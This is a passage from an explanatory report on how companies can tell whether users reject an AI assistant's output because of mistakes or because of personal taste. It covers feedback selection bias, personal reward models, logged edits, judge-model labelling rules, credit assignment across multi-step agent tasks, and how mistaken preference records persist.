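Users also choose which tasks to hand over. The assistant in an earlier example gets 95% of small fixes right and 65% of large redesigns. If two users have *t* = 0.8 for both kinds of work, but nine in ten of the first user's requests are small fixes and nine in ten of the second user's are large redesigns, the first user will accept 74% of the assistant's work and the second 54%. Comparing the users separately on each kind of task removes the difference.

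An upgrade can change which tasks a user gives the assistant. Suppose a new version gets 98% of small fixes and 80% of redesigns right, and the first user responds by requesting more redesigns, so that small fixes drop from 80% to 30% of her requests. Her acceptance rate falls from 71% to 68%, although the assistant has improved at both kinds of task and her taste hasn't changed.

### What the assistant chose to show

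The log also depends on the assistant's choices. Suppose a user wants loops and retry libraries with probability 0.8 each. The assistant's code works on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones in either style, but it uses the library for 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. Over 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, she accepts 66% of the library code and 46% of the loops, solely because the assistant used loops mostly on hard tasks.

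If the software recorded the probability of showing each style, the company can correct for this by weighting every decision by 1 divided by that probability:

| Decisions about library code | Accepted | Probability of being shown | Weighted acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 57.6 of 80 | 0.8 | 72 |
| Hard tasks | 8 of 20 | 0.2 | 40 |

The weighted total is 112 out of 200, or 56%. The same calculation for loops also gives 56%, which again reflects her equal liking for the two styles. This method is called inverse-probability weighting. Chance has a larger effect on its result because each of the 20 decisions on hard tasks counts five times.

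It is simpler to have the assistant choose the style at random, because each style then gets about the same mix of tasks and no weights are needed. Search engines similarly shuffled results to measure the effect of position. But randomisation doesn't separate *c* from *t*, because users will still accept less library code if it fails more often.

An analyst working from existing logs can't randomize the assistant's choices after the fact. If the log lacks the probabilities of those choices, the analyst has to estimate them from what the assistant knew when it chose, which works only if the log recorded all of it. If the assistant never used a library on a hard task, no weighting can make up for the missing cases.

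Users' choices about when to give feedback are harder still to correct for, because nobody sets their probabilities. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only some answers, and who are up to ten times as likely to respond when dissatisfied. They began with real answers that GPT-4 had scored, of which 62.5% counted as good. They hid most of the scores and tried to recover that figure:

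| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| Average of the feedback | 26% |
| Weighting by each topic's response rate | 38% |
| Hierarchical model | 36% |
| Hierarchical model with prior knowledge of response habits | 55% |

The ordinary hierarchical model gave a wrong estimate with a narrow 95% interval, from 33% to 40%. In 50 repeated simulations, none of the model's 95% intervals contained the true value. Each topic provides two counts, the number of responses and the number of positive ones, but has three unknowns: the quality of the answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Pooling data across topics doesn't help when every topic has the same problem.

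The last method succeeded because it started from rough beliefs about how often people click, such as a 7% response rate for satisfied users. Its intervals contained the true value in all 50 simulations but were about 40 percentage points wide. The test also favored the method, since 7% is exactly the middle of the range from which the simulation drew its baseline response rates.

Accept-or-reject logs have fewer gaps than thumbs-up ratings, because users have to answer most proposals. The logs can still be selective if the software records nothing when a user ignores a proposal, or if a filter hides proposals with a high predicted chance of rejection.

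### How much individual taste can a model recover?

Several research groups have built reward models, which predict how much people will like an output, that separate shared preferences from individual ones. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learn shared features from many people, then freeze them and fit only a new user's weights. They also worked out how the data should be collected. For a large number of raters *m* who each judge *n* examples, their limit on the gap between a model's error in training and its error across all users is roughly proportional to

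√((*W*/*n* + *B*) / *m*)

Here *W* is how much the error varies within one person's judgements, and *B* is how much the average error varies between people. More examples per person reduce only the *W* term, so with ten raters some uncertainty remains however many examples they judge. If *W* and *B* are equal, a thousand judgements from a thousand people give a limit about seven times smaller than the same number from ten people. A company should therefore want many users when learning shared features, though it still needs decisions from each user to learn that user's own weights.

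Researchers have so far found little individual taste in real data. Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part, the user's deviation from it, with shrinkage on both. They trained the model on people's choices between pairs of answers. On Community Alignment, where the 200 users had a median of 225 pairs each, the shared part was about 3 percentage points more accurate than a standard reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. For new users with only five pairs, adding a personal part lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

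The method does detect differences in users' tastes when they are strong. Eldagla and colleagues simulated users with strong, opposing tastes, and a direction fitted to each user predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared direction. When they added artificial tastes to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method could still have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that their representation of the text doesn't capture.

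A personal model can appear accurate because of a formatting error in its data. The published code for an earlier method, LoRe, accidentally formatted the preferred and rejected answers differently. The model had learned to recognise the formatting, and correcting the error cut its accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu reached a similar result on PRISM and could say more about why. People differed in stable ways, especially in how they weighed length. The average weight on length was 0.23 on their scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, so if the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers. But the typical participant had only six conversations. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from each half of those conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02.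 The most useful kind of personal information improved predictions by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average user improved them by 1.11 points.

Six conversations give very little data. In the simple model, estimating a *t* of 0.75 to within ten percentage points takes about 72 decisions on correct outputs for each style. Someone who uses a coding assistant all day could supply that many, so estimates may be better for coding assistants. None of these reward-model studies used accept-or-reject logs from a working assistant, and PRISM's answers come from models from 2023.

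### Predicting whether a developer will accept

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (January 2026) did use such logs and found personal history very useful. It analysed about 66,000 decisions made over six months by 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company. It trained a small neural network on the earliest 80% of the decisions and tested it on the rest.

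The network was right 97.3% of the time, but that figure flatters it. The published results imply that developers accepted only about a tenth of the suggestions in the test, so a program that always predicted rejection would be right about 90% of the time. A second test, with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, is more informative:

| Information given to the network | Accuracy on the balanced test |
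|---|---|
| Everything | 92.2% |
| Without the project's history | 90.9% |
| Without the developer's history | 85.3% |
| Without the version of the code editor | 82.6% |

The most useful part of a developer's history was the share of earlier suggestions that she had accepted. This share mostly reflects *b*, her general readiness to accept, and doesn't show why she rejects suggestions. Because *b* cancels out when she chooses between two answers, the finding is consistent with the reward-model results, where personal information barely helped.

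The network predicts decisions well from twelve inputs, none of which describes the suggestion on the screen. Eleven are averages and totals from the developer's or project's past week, and the twelfth is the editor version. The network therefore has no information about whether the code works or how it reads, and it would make the same prediction for a correct suggestion and a copy of it with a bug.

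The company kept the version of the underlying model confidential but confirmed that it tends to rise with the editor version, which can therefore serve as a rough proxy. Developers accepted fewer suggestions in newer editor versions. The company attributes this to code libraries changing while the model's training data did not, which would be a fall in *c*. But different developers may have updated at different times, and the projects may have grown harder. A better comparison would follow the same developers through each update, on similar tasks. The company was also already using a simpler filter, so the log may lack suggestions that the filter held back.

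### Who should a lesson apply to?

Even when the company knows why a user rejected something, it has to decide how widely to apply the lesson. Ai (2026), in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, gives the example of a user who rejects a travel itinerary. The lesson might apply to only the current session, that user, a group of similar users, or everyone. Ai treats this as a credit assignment problem and warns that the wrong answer can spread one person's preference to other people's assistants.

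The shop developer's rejections could belong at any of these levels. The lesson from the endless retry applies to everyone, the one from the network helper applies to her team, and the one from the loop applies only to her. If she rejected a large change because she was about to go home, the lesson should apply only to that session.

A hierarchical model can divide the blame between levels. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she rates outputs on a scale, and gives code with a direct network call 4 points less than the assistant predicted. In past data, such surprises had a variance of 1 between teams, 2 between users on the same team, 1 between one user's sessions, and 4 from chance. With a normal distribution at each level, the best estimate splits the 4 points in the same proportions. A colleague's rating of similar code then shifts the split:

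| Evidence | Team | User | Session | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her rating alone | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A colleague is also 4 points below the prediction | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| A colleague is 4 points above the prediction | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

Yes-or-no decisions need a different formula, but agreement between colleagues still makes a team-wide cause more likely. After a user's first rejection, the assistant should change its behaviour only slightly, and mostly for that user rather than her colleagues.

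The PRISM results suggest that differences between sessions deserve more attention than they usually get. For most of the features Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured, the weight a person gave the feature varied at least as much between conversations as it did between people. Some of this variation followed a pattern, with people valuing length more when they had written a long prompt or were discussing a controversial topic. An assistant that saved every such reaction as a permanent preference would often save one that applied only to that conversation.

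## Using edits, replies and the record of steps

Comparing users and versions helps estimate how often an assistant makes mistakes, but it rarely explains a particular rejection. The user's next action often explains it. She may correct the code herself, type a complaint or ask for something else, and software that logs her decision can usually log these actions too, without asking her anything.

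### What an edit suggests about the cause

Suppose the shop developer asked for three attempts and the assistant's loop makes four, which programmers call an off-by-one error. She rejects the change, copies the code into her own file and replaces "<=" with "<". On another day the loop is correct, but she rejects it, copies it and renames the variable "i" to "attempt" in six places. The first edit points to a competence failure and the second to a taste mismatch. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly:

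odds of a fault after the edit = odds before the edit × P(edit | faulty) / P(edit | correct)

In the running example, half of the rejected outputs are faulty, so the odds start at 1. Suppose experts check several hundred old rejections and count the edits that followed:

| What she did next | After rejecting faulty code | After rejecting correct code | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
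| Corrected a condition | 40% | 4% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Only renamed variables | 5% | 30% | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Made no edit | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.44 |

The rejection's weight as evidence of her taste changes from 0.5 to 0.09 if she corrected the condition, and to 0.86 if she did the renaming. The renaming also shows what she wanted, so the preference model can learn that she likes descriptive names. From the rejection alone, it might have learned that she dislikes loops. A rejection without an edit stays almost as ambiguous as before. Many rejections with a third cause will fall in that row, since nobody edits code that a colleague has already replaced.

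She may also fix the condition and rename the variable in the same edit. Evidence for one cause normally makes the other less likely, but this edit shows both causes directly, so the company should record both.

Likelihood ratios from different sources can be multiplied only if the sources are independent once we know whether the output was faulty. The imperfect check in the earlier example failed 80% of faulty outputs and 5% of correct ones, a ratio of 16. If the check failed and the user then corrected a condition, the combined ratio would be 160 and the probability of a fault would be 0.99. But if she made the correction because she had seen the same check fail, the correction adds little evidence, and 0.99 is too high.

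A company can sort edits automatically by running the assistant's version and the user's version through the same tests. If the user's version passes where the assistant's failed, she probably fixed a fault. If both behave identically, the edit is more likely to be a matter of taste, although she may have made the code faster or safer in a way the tests don't measure. A taste edit can also be mistaken for a fix because it changes the code's behaviour. For example, changing three attempts to five is a matter of taste if the request never gave a number.

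The same analysis works for acceptances. If she accepts the loop and corrects its condition two minutes later, the acceptance hid a competence failure.

### Training on logged edits

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a logged edit supports three kinds of training:

- Supervision: train the model to produce the edited text.
- Preference: treat the edit as a comparison that the edited text won.
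- Cost: measure how much the user changed, and train the model to keep that amount low.

They prove that each method has a weakness. Supervised training works well if users keep editing until the text is what they want, but if they stop early, the model learns to copy their half-finished work. Preference training only requires the edited text to be better than the original, but the log must cover the kinds of output the trained model might produce. Learning from the amount of editing makes the best use of the data when a simple function can predict that amount.

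The theory rests on an assumption about how people edit:

q(B | A) / q(A | B) = π(B) / π(A)

Here *q*(B | A) is the probability that the user changes A into B, and π gives the probability that an ideal assistant would write each text. If an ideal assistant would write B four times as often as A, users are four times as likely to change A into B as the reverse. The Bradley–Terry formula follows from this, which justifies treating edits as comparisons. But the ideal assistant is both correct and to the user's taste, so π combines correctness and taste, which this problem requires separating.

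Misra and colleagues tested the methods on two tasks from a 2024 paper by Gao and colleagues, *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. An assistant writes emails or summaries, and a language model plays a user with hidden tastes, such as a professional greeting or brief bullet points, and edits the drafts to match. A "strong" user edits for all of these tastes each time, and a "weak" user for only some of them. The table shows how much a strong user still had to edit after training, relative to the length of the draft:

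| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervision | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, supervision did worse when the edits came from a weak user. No method was best in every setting. Switching between models had the smallest worst-case gap, by a narrow margin, but it isn't an offline method because it needs new edits from users while it runs. Misra and colleagues left out learning from cost alone because it was hard to implement.

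The simulated users edited to satisfy hidden tastes, so these results don't show what happens when a log also contains corrected mistakes. Edit size is a particularly poor guide in such a log. Counted in words and symbols, the off-by-one correction has a size of 1 and the renaming has a size of 6. A system that learned from edit size alone would prioritize the variable name over the bug.

### Agents that store corrections

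Some agents save what a user tells them as written notes instead of retraining the model. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks about unclear requests before it acts and accepts corrections afterwards. In the paper's example, the agent has noted that Kate likes Coke and brings her one when she is sleepy. She replies that she prefers tea when sleepy. A language model checks whether her reply contains personal information worth keeping, and the agent then updates its notes.

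Liang and colleagues distinguish between errors caused by missing preferences and errors caused by outdated ones. Asking first helps when a preference is missing, but an agent with an outdated note has no apparent reason to ask. They prove that if preferences change and the agent never uses corrections, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If it updates after the first mistake following each change, it makes at most roughly as many mistakes as there are changes.

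The proof counts any action other than the best one under the user's true preferences as a mistake, and assumes that a correction reveals the best action. It doesn't account for an agent that knows Kate wants Sprite but picks up the wrong can. If she then says "I wanted Sprite", she is only stating a preference the agent already knew.

Comparing the action with the notes the agent had at the time would catch many such cases. If the notes listed Sprite and the agent brought Coke, the correction is evidence about the agent's competence. If the notes listed Coke, her taste has changed or the note was too general. If the notes didn't mention drinks, the preference was missing. The comparison requires only the old notes and the record of the agent's actions, so a company can do it offline.

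### Rules for reading the next message

A reply is harder to interpret than an edit, because people use the same words for different purposes. *The Verification Horizon* includes the full instructions that the Qwen team gave its judge model for reading engineers' replies to a coding assistant. Some of the rules are:

| The user's next message | Label |
|---|---|
| Says that the result works | Positive |
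| Builds on the result, for example by adding a field to its data structure | Positive |
| Pastes an error from running the assistant's code | Negative |
| Asks "Did you forget to add the index?" | Negative |
| Says "okay" and moves on to a new task | Neutral |
| Changes the user's own earlier instruction | Neutral |
| Asks for a different login method, having specified none before | Neutral |

The judge must quote the words that support its label and choose "neutral" when the evidence is unclear. Its own assessment of the work must not affect the label. If the user praises code that contains a bug, the label is positive, and the judge records the bug in a separate field.

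The judge labelled 76.6% of messages neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, excluding the first message of each session, which only sets the task. When things go well, people rarely comment and instead give the next instruction, so a missing complaint is weak evidence of approval.

The login rule fits this report's definition of taste, because nobody had specified a method, and it protects the competence model. But a neutral label discards the user's preference, which the preference model needs.

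Other rules treat similar tastes as negative. Feedback gets a negative label if the user rejects a design the assistant has already built and says "I don't want X, I want Y". "Too complicated, use something simpler" also gets a negative label. Whether a taste mismatch counts against the assistant can therefore depend on how bluntly the user expresses it.

### Asking a language model for the cause

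The Qwen team's judge also gave each negative message one of six reasons: execution error (56.6%), misunderstanding (21.1%), omission (8.9%), doing more than the user asked (6.3%), inefficiency (4.9%) and poor communication (2.1%). None of the six is taste, and objections that look like taste are scattered among them. For example, the judge put a request for a summary in a few paragraphs, with fewer small pieces, under poor communication, and "Cancel the timer approach" under misunderstanding.

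If several reasons apply, the judge must choose the one highest on a fixed list that runs from execution error to communication. A message that complains about both a bug and the layout therefore counts only as a bug report. This rule is sensible given the team's aim of training a more capable assistant, but it makes taste look rarer than it is.

A prompt for separating causes needs different categories, which could be competence, taste, a third cause and "cannot tell", with more than one answer allowed. For every competence failure, the prompt should require the judge to identify which requirement the output broke and where someone had stated it, so the judge has to see the request and the project's documents as well as the reply.

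The labels also need testing against users' own reasons. The Qwen team supports its labels by reporting that the judge labelled 60.8% of messages negative in failed sessions and 7.6% in successful ones, but the same judge decided which sessions had failed, so it could be wrong in both places. A better test would be to ask some users for their reason when they reject something, as METR asked its maintainers, and compare their answers with the labels of a judge that hasn't seen them. Perfect agreement is unrealistic, since human readers of rejected bug fixes often disagreed about the reason too.

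Once a company knows how often the judge agrees with users, it can treat the judge's label as evidence of why a user rejected something. Suppose the judge labels as "taste" 70% of the rejections that users attribute to taste and 20% of those they attribute to faults. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, so if the two causes start out equally likely, the label raises the probability of taste from 0.50 to 0.78. More than one in five rejections labeled "taste" would still be due to faults.

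### Users who don't explain themselves

Labels based on replies exist only for users who reply. In Nakashima and colleagues' sample, about two-thirds of rejections had no stated reason, and users who explain their rejections may have different reasons from those who don't.

Suppose 100 rejections include 50 for faults and 50 for taste. Users explain 60% of the faults, because they want a working version, but only 20% of the taste mismatches, because it is easier to write the code their own way. The judge therefore receives 40 explanations, 30 of them about faults. Even if it labels all 40 correctly, a company relying on these labels would conclude that faults cause 75% of rejections, when they cause 50% of all rejections and only 33% of the 60 unexplained ones.

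Silence is therefore evidence too. Its likelihood ratio for a fault over a taste is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, so it makes a fault less likely. But we can't learn how often people stay silent for each cause from the explained rejections alone. The simpler methods in Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation of missing feedback failed because they lacked the same information. Running correctness checks on a random sample of silent rejections would supply it, because the checks don't depend on whether anyone explained.

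Some people also explain far more than others. The Qwen team's data come from senior engineers at one company, and the team describes their replies as grounded in clear technical reasoning. A beginner who sees that something is wrong might write only "no", or nothing. A company can give each user the same total weight so that the most talkative don't dominate the results, but that doesn't help with users who never write.

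When users give no explicit feedback, other signals remain, such as how long they looked at an output or whether they returned to it. Interaction-grounded learning (IGL) tries to infer satisfaction from such signals without anyone deciding in advance what each one means. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023), by two IGL researchers, uses the example of a dog owner who doesn't know what the dog likes. The method requires that randomly chosen actions rarely please the dog and that the dog's reactions depend on whether they did. If the dog barks at nearly everything and seldom wags its tail, wagging is probably the sign of pleasure. IGL learns to interpret the reactions and to choose better actions at the same time.

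An early version of interaction-grounded learning (IGL) assumed only two hidden states, pleased or not, and could misclassify a rare sign of fear as pleasure. A later version, IGL-P, added a third state and used some labelled examples to distinguish very good reactions from very bad ones. It also learns separately for different kinds of users, because the same reaction can mean different things from different people. In a test on image recommendations for Windows users, it received as much desirable feedback as Microsoft's existing system and fewer negative signals. On data from Facebook news pages, whose readers use emoji reactions differently, it gave more consistent recommendations across groups of readers.

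These were recommender systems, and the first condition, that satisfaction is rare, is a problem for assistants. If a user accepts 60% of what she sees, the condition fails and the method could interpret the signals backwards. Its hidden states also describe how pleased a user is, but not why. Replacing them with "faulty", "unwanted" and "fine" would probably require labelled examples of each, just as IGL-P needed labels to separate its two extremes.

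### One rejection at the end of five steps

All of this concerns a single output, but an agent may take many steps before the user decides. Suppose the shop developer asks an agent to book her a flight to a conference that starts on 5 May. She asks to arrive the day before and to pay with the company card. After five steps, the agent shows her a summary and asks for approval, and she clicks "reject".

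| Step | Kind of choice | Evidence | Probability that it is right or wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Right or wrong | Her request | 0.95 |
| Airline | Taste | Her past decisions | 0.80 |
| Seat | Taste | Her past decisions | 0.70 |
| Passenger name | Right or wrong | Her travel profile | 0.98 |
| Payment card | Right or wrong | Her request | 0.97 |

Whether a choice can be a mistake or is only a matter of taste depends on what the user said. If she had asked for an aisle seat, booking her a different one would also be a mistake.

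Suppose she accepts only if all five are satisfactory, with no third causes, and that the steps are independent. The probability that she accepts is the product of the last column, or 0.51. Given a rejection, the probability that a particular step was at fault is

(1 − its probability) / (1 − 0.51)

which gives 0.61 for the seat, 0.40 for the airline, 0.10 for the date, 0.06 for the card and 0.04 for the name. These probabilities overlap, as before.

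The agent's record can show whether the date, name and card were correct, which covers three of the five possible reasons for the rejection. If all three were correct, the probabilities for the seat and airline rise to 0.68 and 0.45. If the agent booked 5 May instead of 4 May, that error alone explains the rejection, and the probabilities for the seat and airline return to their starting values of 0.30 and 0.20. The rejection should then not change what the preference model has learned about seats or airlines.

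Steps often affect one another, which makes the real calculation harder. If the assistant gets the date wrong, the only airline with free seats may be one the user dislikes. She would then see an airline she dislikes, but the mistake was the date, chosen a step earlier.

Research on training agents has a similar problem, because the agent often learns only whether the whole task succeeded. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the final outcome to revise its estimate of each step's value. *GraphHCA* (2026) does this with less computation by dividing the probability of success after a step by the probability before it. In the booking example, choosing the right date raises the probability of acceptance from 0.51 to 0.53, a ratio of 1.05, while a wrong date gives a ratio of 0. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) also uses the environment's responses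 during the task, which for a booking might include a message that the bank declined the card.

This credit shows where a task went wrong but not what kind of error occurred. In this model, a disliked seat and a wrong date both reduce the probability of success to 0. Identifying the kind of error requires looking at the type of step, as in the table.

### Credit from the user's next message

Many agents talk to the user along the way, and then each reply can help locate the problem. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, built a training method on this idea, called Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA). It treats everything the agent does between two user messages as one segment and scores the segment by the user's next reaction, *f*:

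| Next reaction | *f* |
|---|---|
| Confirms, ends the conversation or gives requested information | +1 |
| Gives a vague or invalid reply | 0 |
| Asks for clarification, challenges the solution or changes their mind | −1 |

The agent attempts the same task several times with a simulated user, and each attempt gets a final result *R* of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the credit for a segment is

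*A*(outcome) = (*R* − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

*A*(reaction) = (*f* − mean of *f*) / (standard deviation of *f*)

*A*(total) = *A*(outcome) + λ × *A*(reaction)

The mean and standard deviation of *f* are calculated over all the attempts that reach the same point, including the one being scored. With λ set to 0.5, the final result still has the most influence overall.

Suppose four attempts at the flight booking all fail. *R* is always 0, so no attempt is better than average and the agent learns nothing from training on outcomes alone. But after the agent proposed a seat, two of the simulated users confirmed it and two objected. The mean reaction is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the two confirmed proposals receive a credit of +0.5 and the other two −0.5. Groups with identical results are common. In Zhao and colleagues' training runs, all attempts succeeded or all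 failed in 39% of groups for the smaller model and 31% for the larger one.

Tests on nine sets of simulated customer-service tasks compared FACA with training on outcomes alone, using three training runs for each model and method. FACA raised average success from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. The larger model's success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6% on one set of telecom tasks but fell from 69.0% to 62.3% on one set of retail tasks.

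To find out whether the reactions themselves mattered, Zhao and colleagues altered them in single training runs of the smaller model:

| Reactions used in training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Matched to the right segment | 39.4% |
| None | 34.7% |
| Shifted by one segment | 33.9% |
| Random | 32.7% |
| Reversed | 15.1% |

The method therefore needs both the right reaction and the right place. Zhao and colleagues suggest that telecom gained most because those users carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened, so their replies show whether the last instruction worked. Users can't see mistakes inside the agent's tools. In the booking example, her replies would be most informative about the airline and seat, which she can judge at once, and less informative about a card number that the agent entered out of sight. Records of the agent's actions are most useful for the steps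 that her replies are likely to miss.

FACA doesn't separate the assistant's mistakes from the user's tastes, because it records the same −1 when a user challenges a wrong date, objects to a middle seat or decides to take the train instead. Zhao and colleagues note that a change of mind may have nothing to do with the agent. Their simulated user also privately labelled each message with the kind of reaction it was. They have yet to test the method on real users, whose reactions would have to be inferred from the text. An ordinary log also contains only one attempt at each booking, so there is no group of attempts to compare it with.

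The Qwen team came closer to an offline version, using real logs. It labelled each stretch of the assistant's work by the user's next message, then trained a model to make the positive stretches more likely and the negative ones less likely. The model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the same logs, and its score on an internal set of engineering tasks rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. In a separate test, leaving the negative stretches out of ordinary training lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. Rejected work evidently contains a lot worth learning, much as a rejected booking may have four good steps out of five. All these benchmarks measure whether tasks were done correctly or as instructed, so the gains are weak evidence about whether the model learned users' tastes.

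### Removing one element and running the task again

If the user said nothing until the end, another option is to change one element, run the task again and see whether the result improves. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, do this for the notes in an agent's memory. They restore the environment to the moment of a past decision and run the agent twice, once with a particular note and once without it. The note's credit is the difference:

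credit of note *i* = *V*(*S* with *i*) − *V*(*S*)

*V* is the reward the agent earns from that point on, and *S* is the set of other notes it can see. The credit applies only to one situation, since the same note may be vital after a failed step and useless an hour later.

Across 1,041 such comparisons on 45 simulated household tasks, the note made no measurable difference in 86.9%. A note's credit averaged 0.176 just after failures and 0.029 otherwise, and it had almost no correlation with how relevant the note looked to the situation. Guo and colleagues then trained a small model to predict the credits, so that an agent could choose notes without rerunning anything. The predictions were only modestly accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.22, but they were enough to improve the choice of notes. With a limit of 500 tokens of notes, the agent completed 86.6% of new tasks, compared with 65.7%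 when it chose notes by keyword and 82.8% for the best rival method.

Removing one element at a time can miss a cause. Suppose the travel agent has two notes saying the developer likes cheap seats, and so books her a middle seat. Removing either note changes nothing because the other remains, so both appear harmless. MemCredit reduces this problem by testing each note alongside many different sets of other notes, including none.

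The same thing happens with the booking's steps. Of 100 bookings with the right date, name and card, she would accept 56. She would reject 24 only for the seat, 14 only for the airline and 6 for both. If the seat were replaced with one she is sure to like, she would accept the 24, and if the airline were replaced in the same way, she would accept the 14. She would accept the other 6 only if both were replaced, so testing one change at a time would not identify a cause for those rejections.

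The main difficulty with reruns is that working out which bookings a change would rescue requires knowing what she would have decided. The household tasks have a built-in reward, so the computer can score every new attempt. But a rerun of the booking produces a trip she has never seen, and the log contains only her decision about the old one. A correctness check can score the new trip's date, name and card, but scoring the airline and seat requires a substitute for her judgment, such as the preference model or a language model that plays her part. How faithfully such a simulated user behaves is a separate question.

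A stand-in can't reveal anything new about her taste. If the company's preference model had the two probabilities swapped, with 0.70 for the airline and 0.80 for the seat, the company would attribute 24 of the rejections to the airline alone and 14 to the seat alone. Rerunning the booking a thousand times would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong split. Her past decisions about real bookings that differed only in the seat would be better evidence, if she has made enough of them.

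Reruns are more useful for explaining the agent's own choice. If it books an aisle seat when both notes about cheap seats are removed, the notes caused it to book the middle seat, whether or not she likes that seat. The rerun requires a saved copy of the flights, prices and available seats from that day. On the live site, the agent might choose differently because someone else had taken the middle seat.

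## What goes wrong when the wrong cause is learned

A wrong guess about why a user rejected one suggestion does little harm until the assistant acts on it. The harm then builds up, because what the assistant offers next determines which decisions the company will collect.

### A false dislike

Suppose the shop developer likes code changes to come with automated tests. Option A is a change with tests, and option B is the same change without them. The assistant writes code changes well but tests poorly, so option A works only half the time.

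| | Wants it if correct (*t*) | Correct now (*c*) | Accepted now | Accepted once *c* is 0.95 for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: change with tests | 0.90 | 0.50 | 45% | 85.5% |
| B: change alone | 0.60 | 0.95 | 57% | 57% |

For now the assistant should offer B, which she accepts more often, but it would be a mistake to record that she prefers changes without tests. As with the retry libraries earlier, the options fail at different rates, so her acceptance rates rank them in the opposite order from her tastes.

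The false record does no damage until the assistant improves. Suppose a new version writes good tests and gets A right 95% of the time. A company that had stored *c* and *t* separately would multiply 0.95 by 0.90 and switch to A. It could have calculated in advance that A overtakes B once *c* for A passes 0.57/0.90, or about 0.63. It could measure *c* by running A on old requests and checking the results, without showing her anything.

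A company that had stored the acceptance rates as her tastes would have *t* = 0.45 for A and 0.57 for B. Even after measuring the new *c*, it would predict that she accepts 43% of A and 54% of B, and it would keep offering B. If A never failed again, its prediction for A still could not rise above 45%, because the stored taste includes the effect of the assistant's old faults.

Only new decisions about A can correct the record, and an assistant that has stopped offering A will not get any. Suppose it still offers A in one proposal out of 20, and the record holds 100 old decisions about A. The user accepts A from the new version 85.5% of the time, but the old rejections stay in the average. It takes 43 new decisions about A, or about 860 proposals, for A's average to overtake B's.

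Those occasional trials reduce acceptances only slightly. Before the upgrade, offering A in 5 of every 100 proposals lowers the number accepted by 0.6 on average, whereas never offering it after the upgrade lowers the number by 28.5.

### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, a paper on how people and organisations learn, Denrell and March (2001) called this trap the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. A learner that repeats what worked will avoid whatever looked bad at first. If an option looked better than it is, the learner tries it again and finds out, but if it looked worse than it is, the learner stays away and the mistake remains. They found that this effect works against new and risky options in particular.

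In the original effect, the first impression is wrong because of bad luck. The developer's 45% was accurate when the assistant recorded it but later went out of date. In *Revisiting the competency trap*, Denrell and Le Mens (2020) studied a case closer to hers, in which some options improve with practice. They showed that even a rational learner with foresight who explores optimally comes to prefer options that start well and decline over options with the same expected value that start badly and improve. An assistant's skill at writing tests may also depend on practice. If the company trains on its logs, dropping A removes the examples from which the assistant could have learned to do A properly.

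An assistant doesn't have to drop an option completely for the bias to appear. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries an option *k* times, then *h* more times if the average result was above the true mean and only *l* more times if it was below. With normally distributed results whose standard deviation is *s*, the final average is off by

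bias = −*s*√*k* (*h* − *l*) / (√(2π) (*k* + *l*)(*k* + *h*))

When learners take two trials and then either ten more or one more, their estimates are too low by 0.14 standard deviations on average, and about 59% of learners end up with an estimate below the true value. The bias grows with *s*, so noisier results make it worse, and it shrinks as the number of trials grows.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a user accepts an option half the time. The assistant shows it three times, then nine more times if she accepted at least two, and once more otherwise. With nine more decisions, her observed acceptance rate ends at 56% on average, because they pull it most of the way back toward 50%. With only one more, it ends at 31% on average, because a single decision moves it only slightly. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected estimate is 44%, below her true rate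 of 50%.

With many such users, the company can remove the bias from the overall rate by dividing total acceptances by total showings. In this example, that gives 8 acceptances for every 16 showings, or 50%. But a personal assistant acts on each user's own record, where the bias remains.

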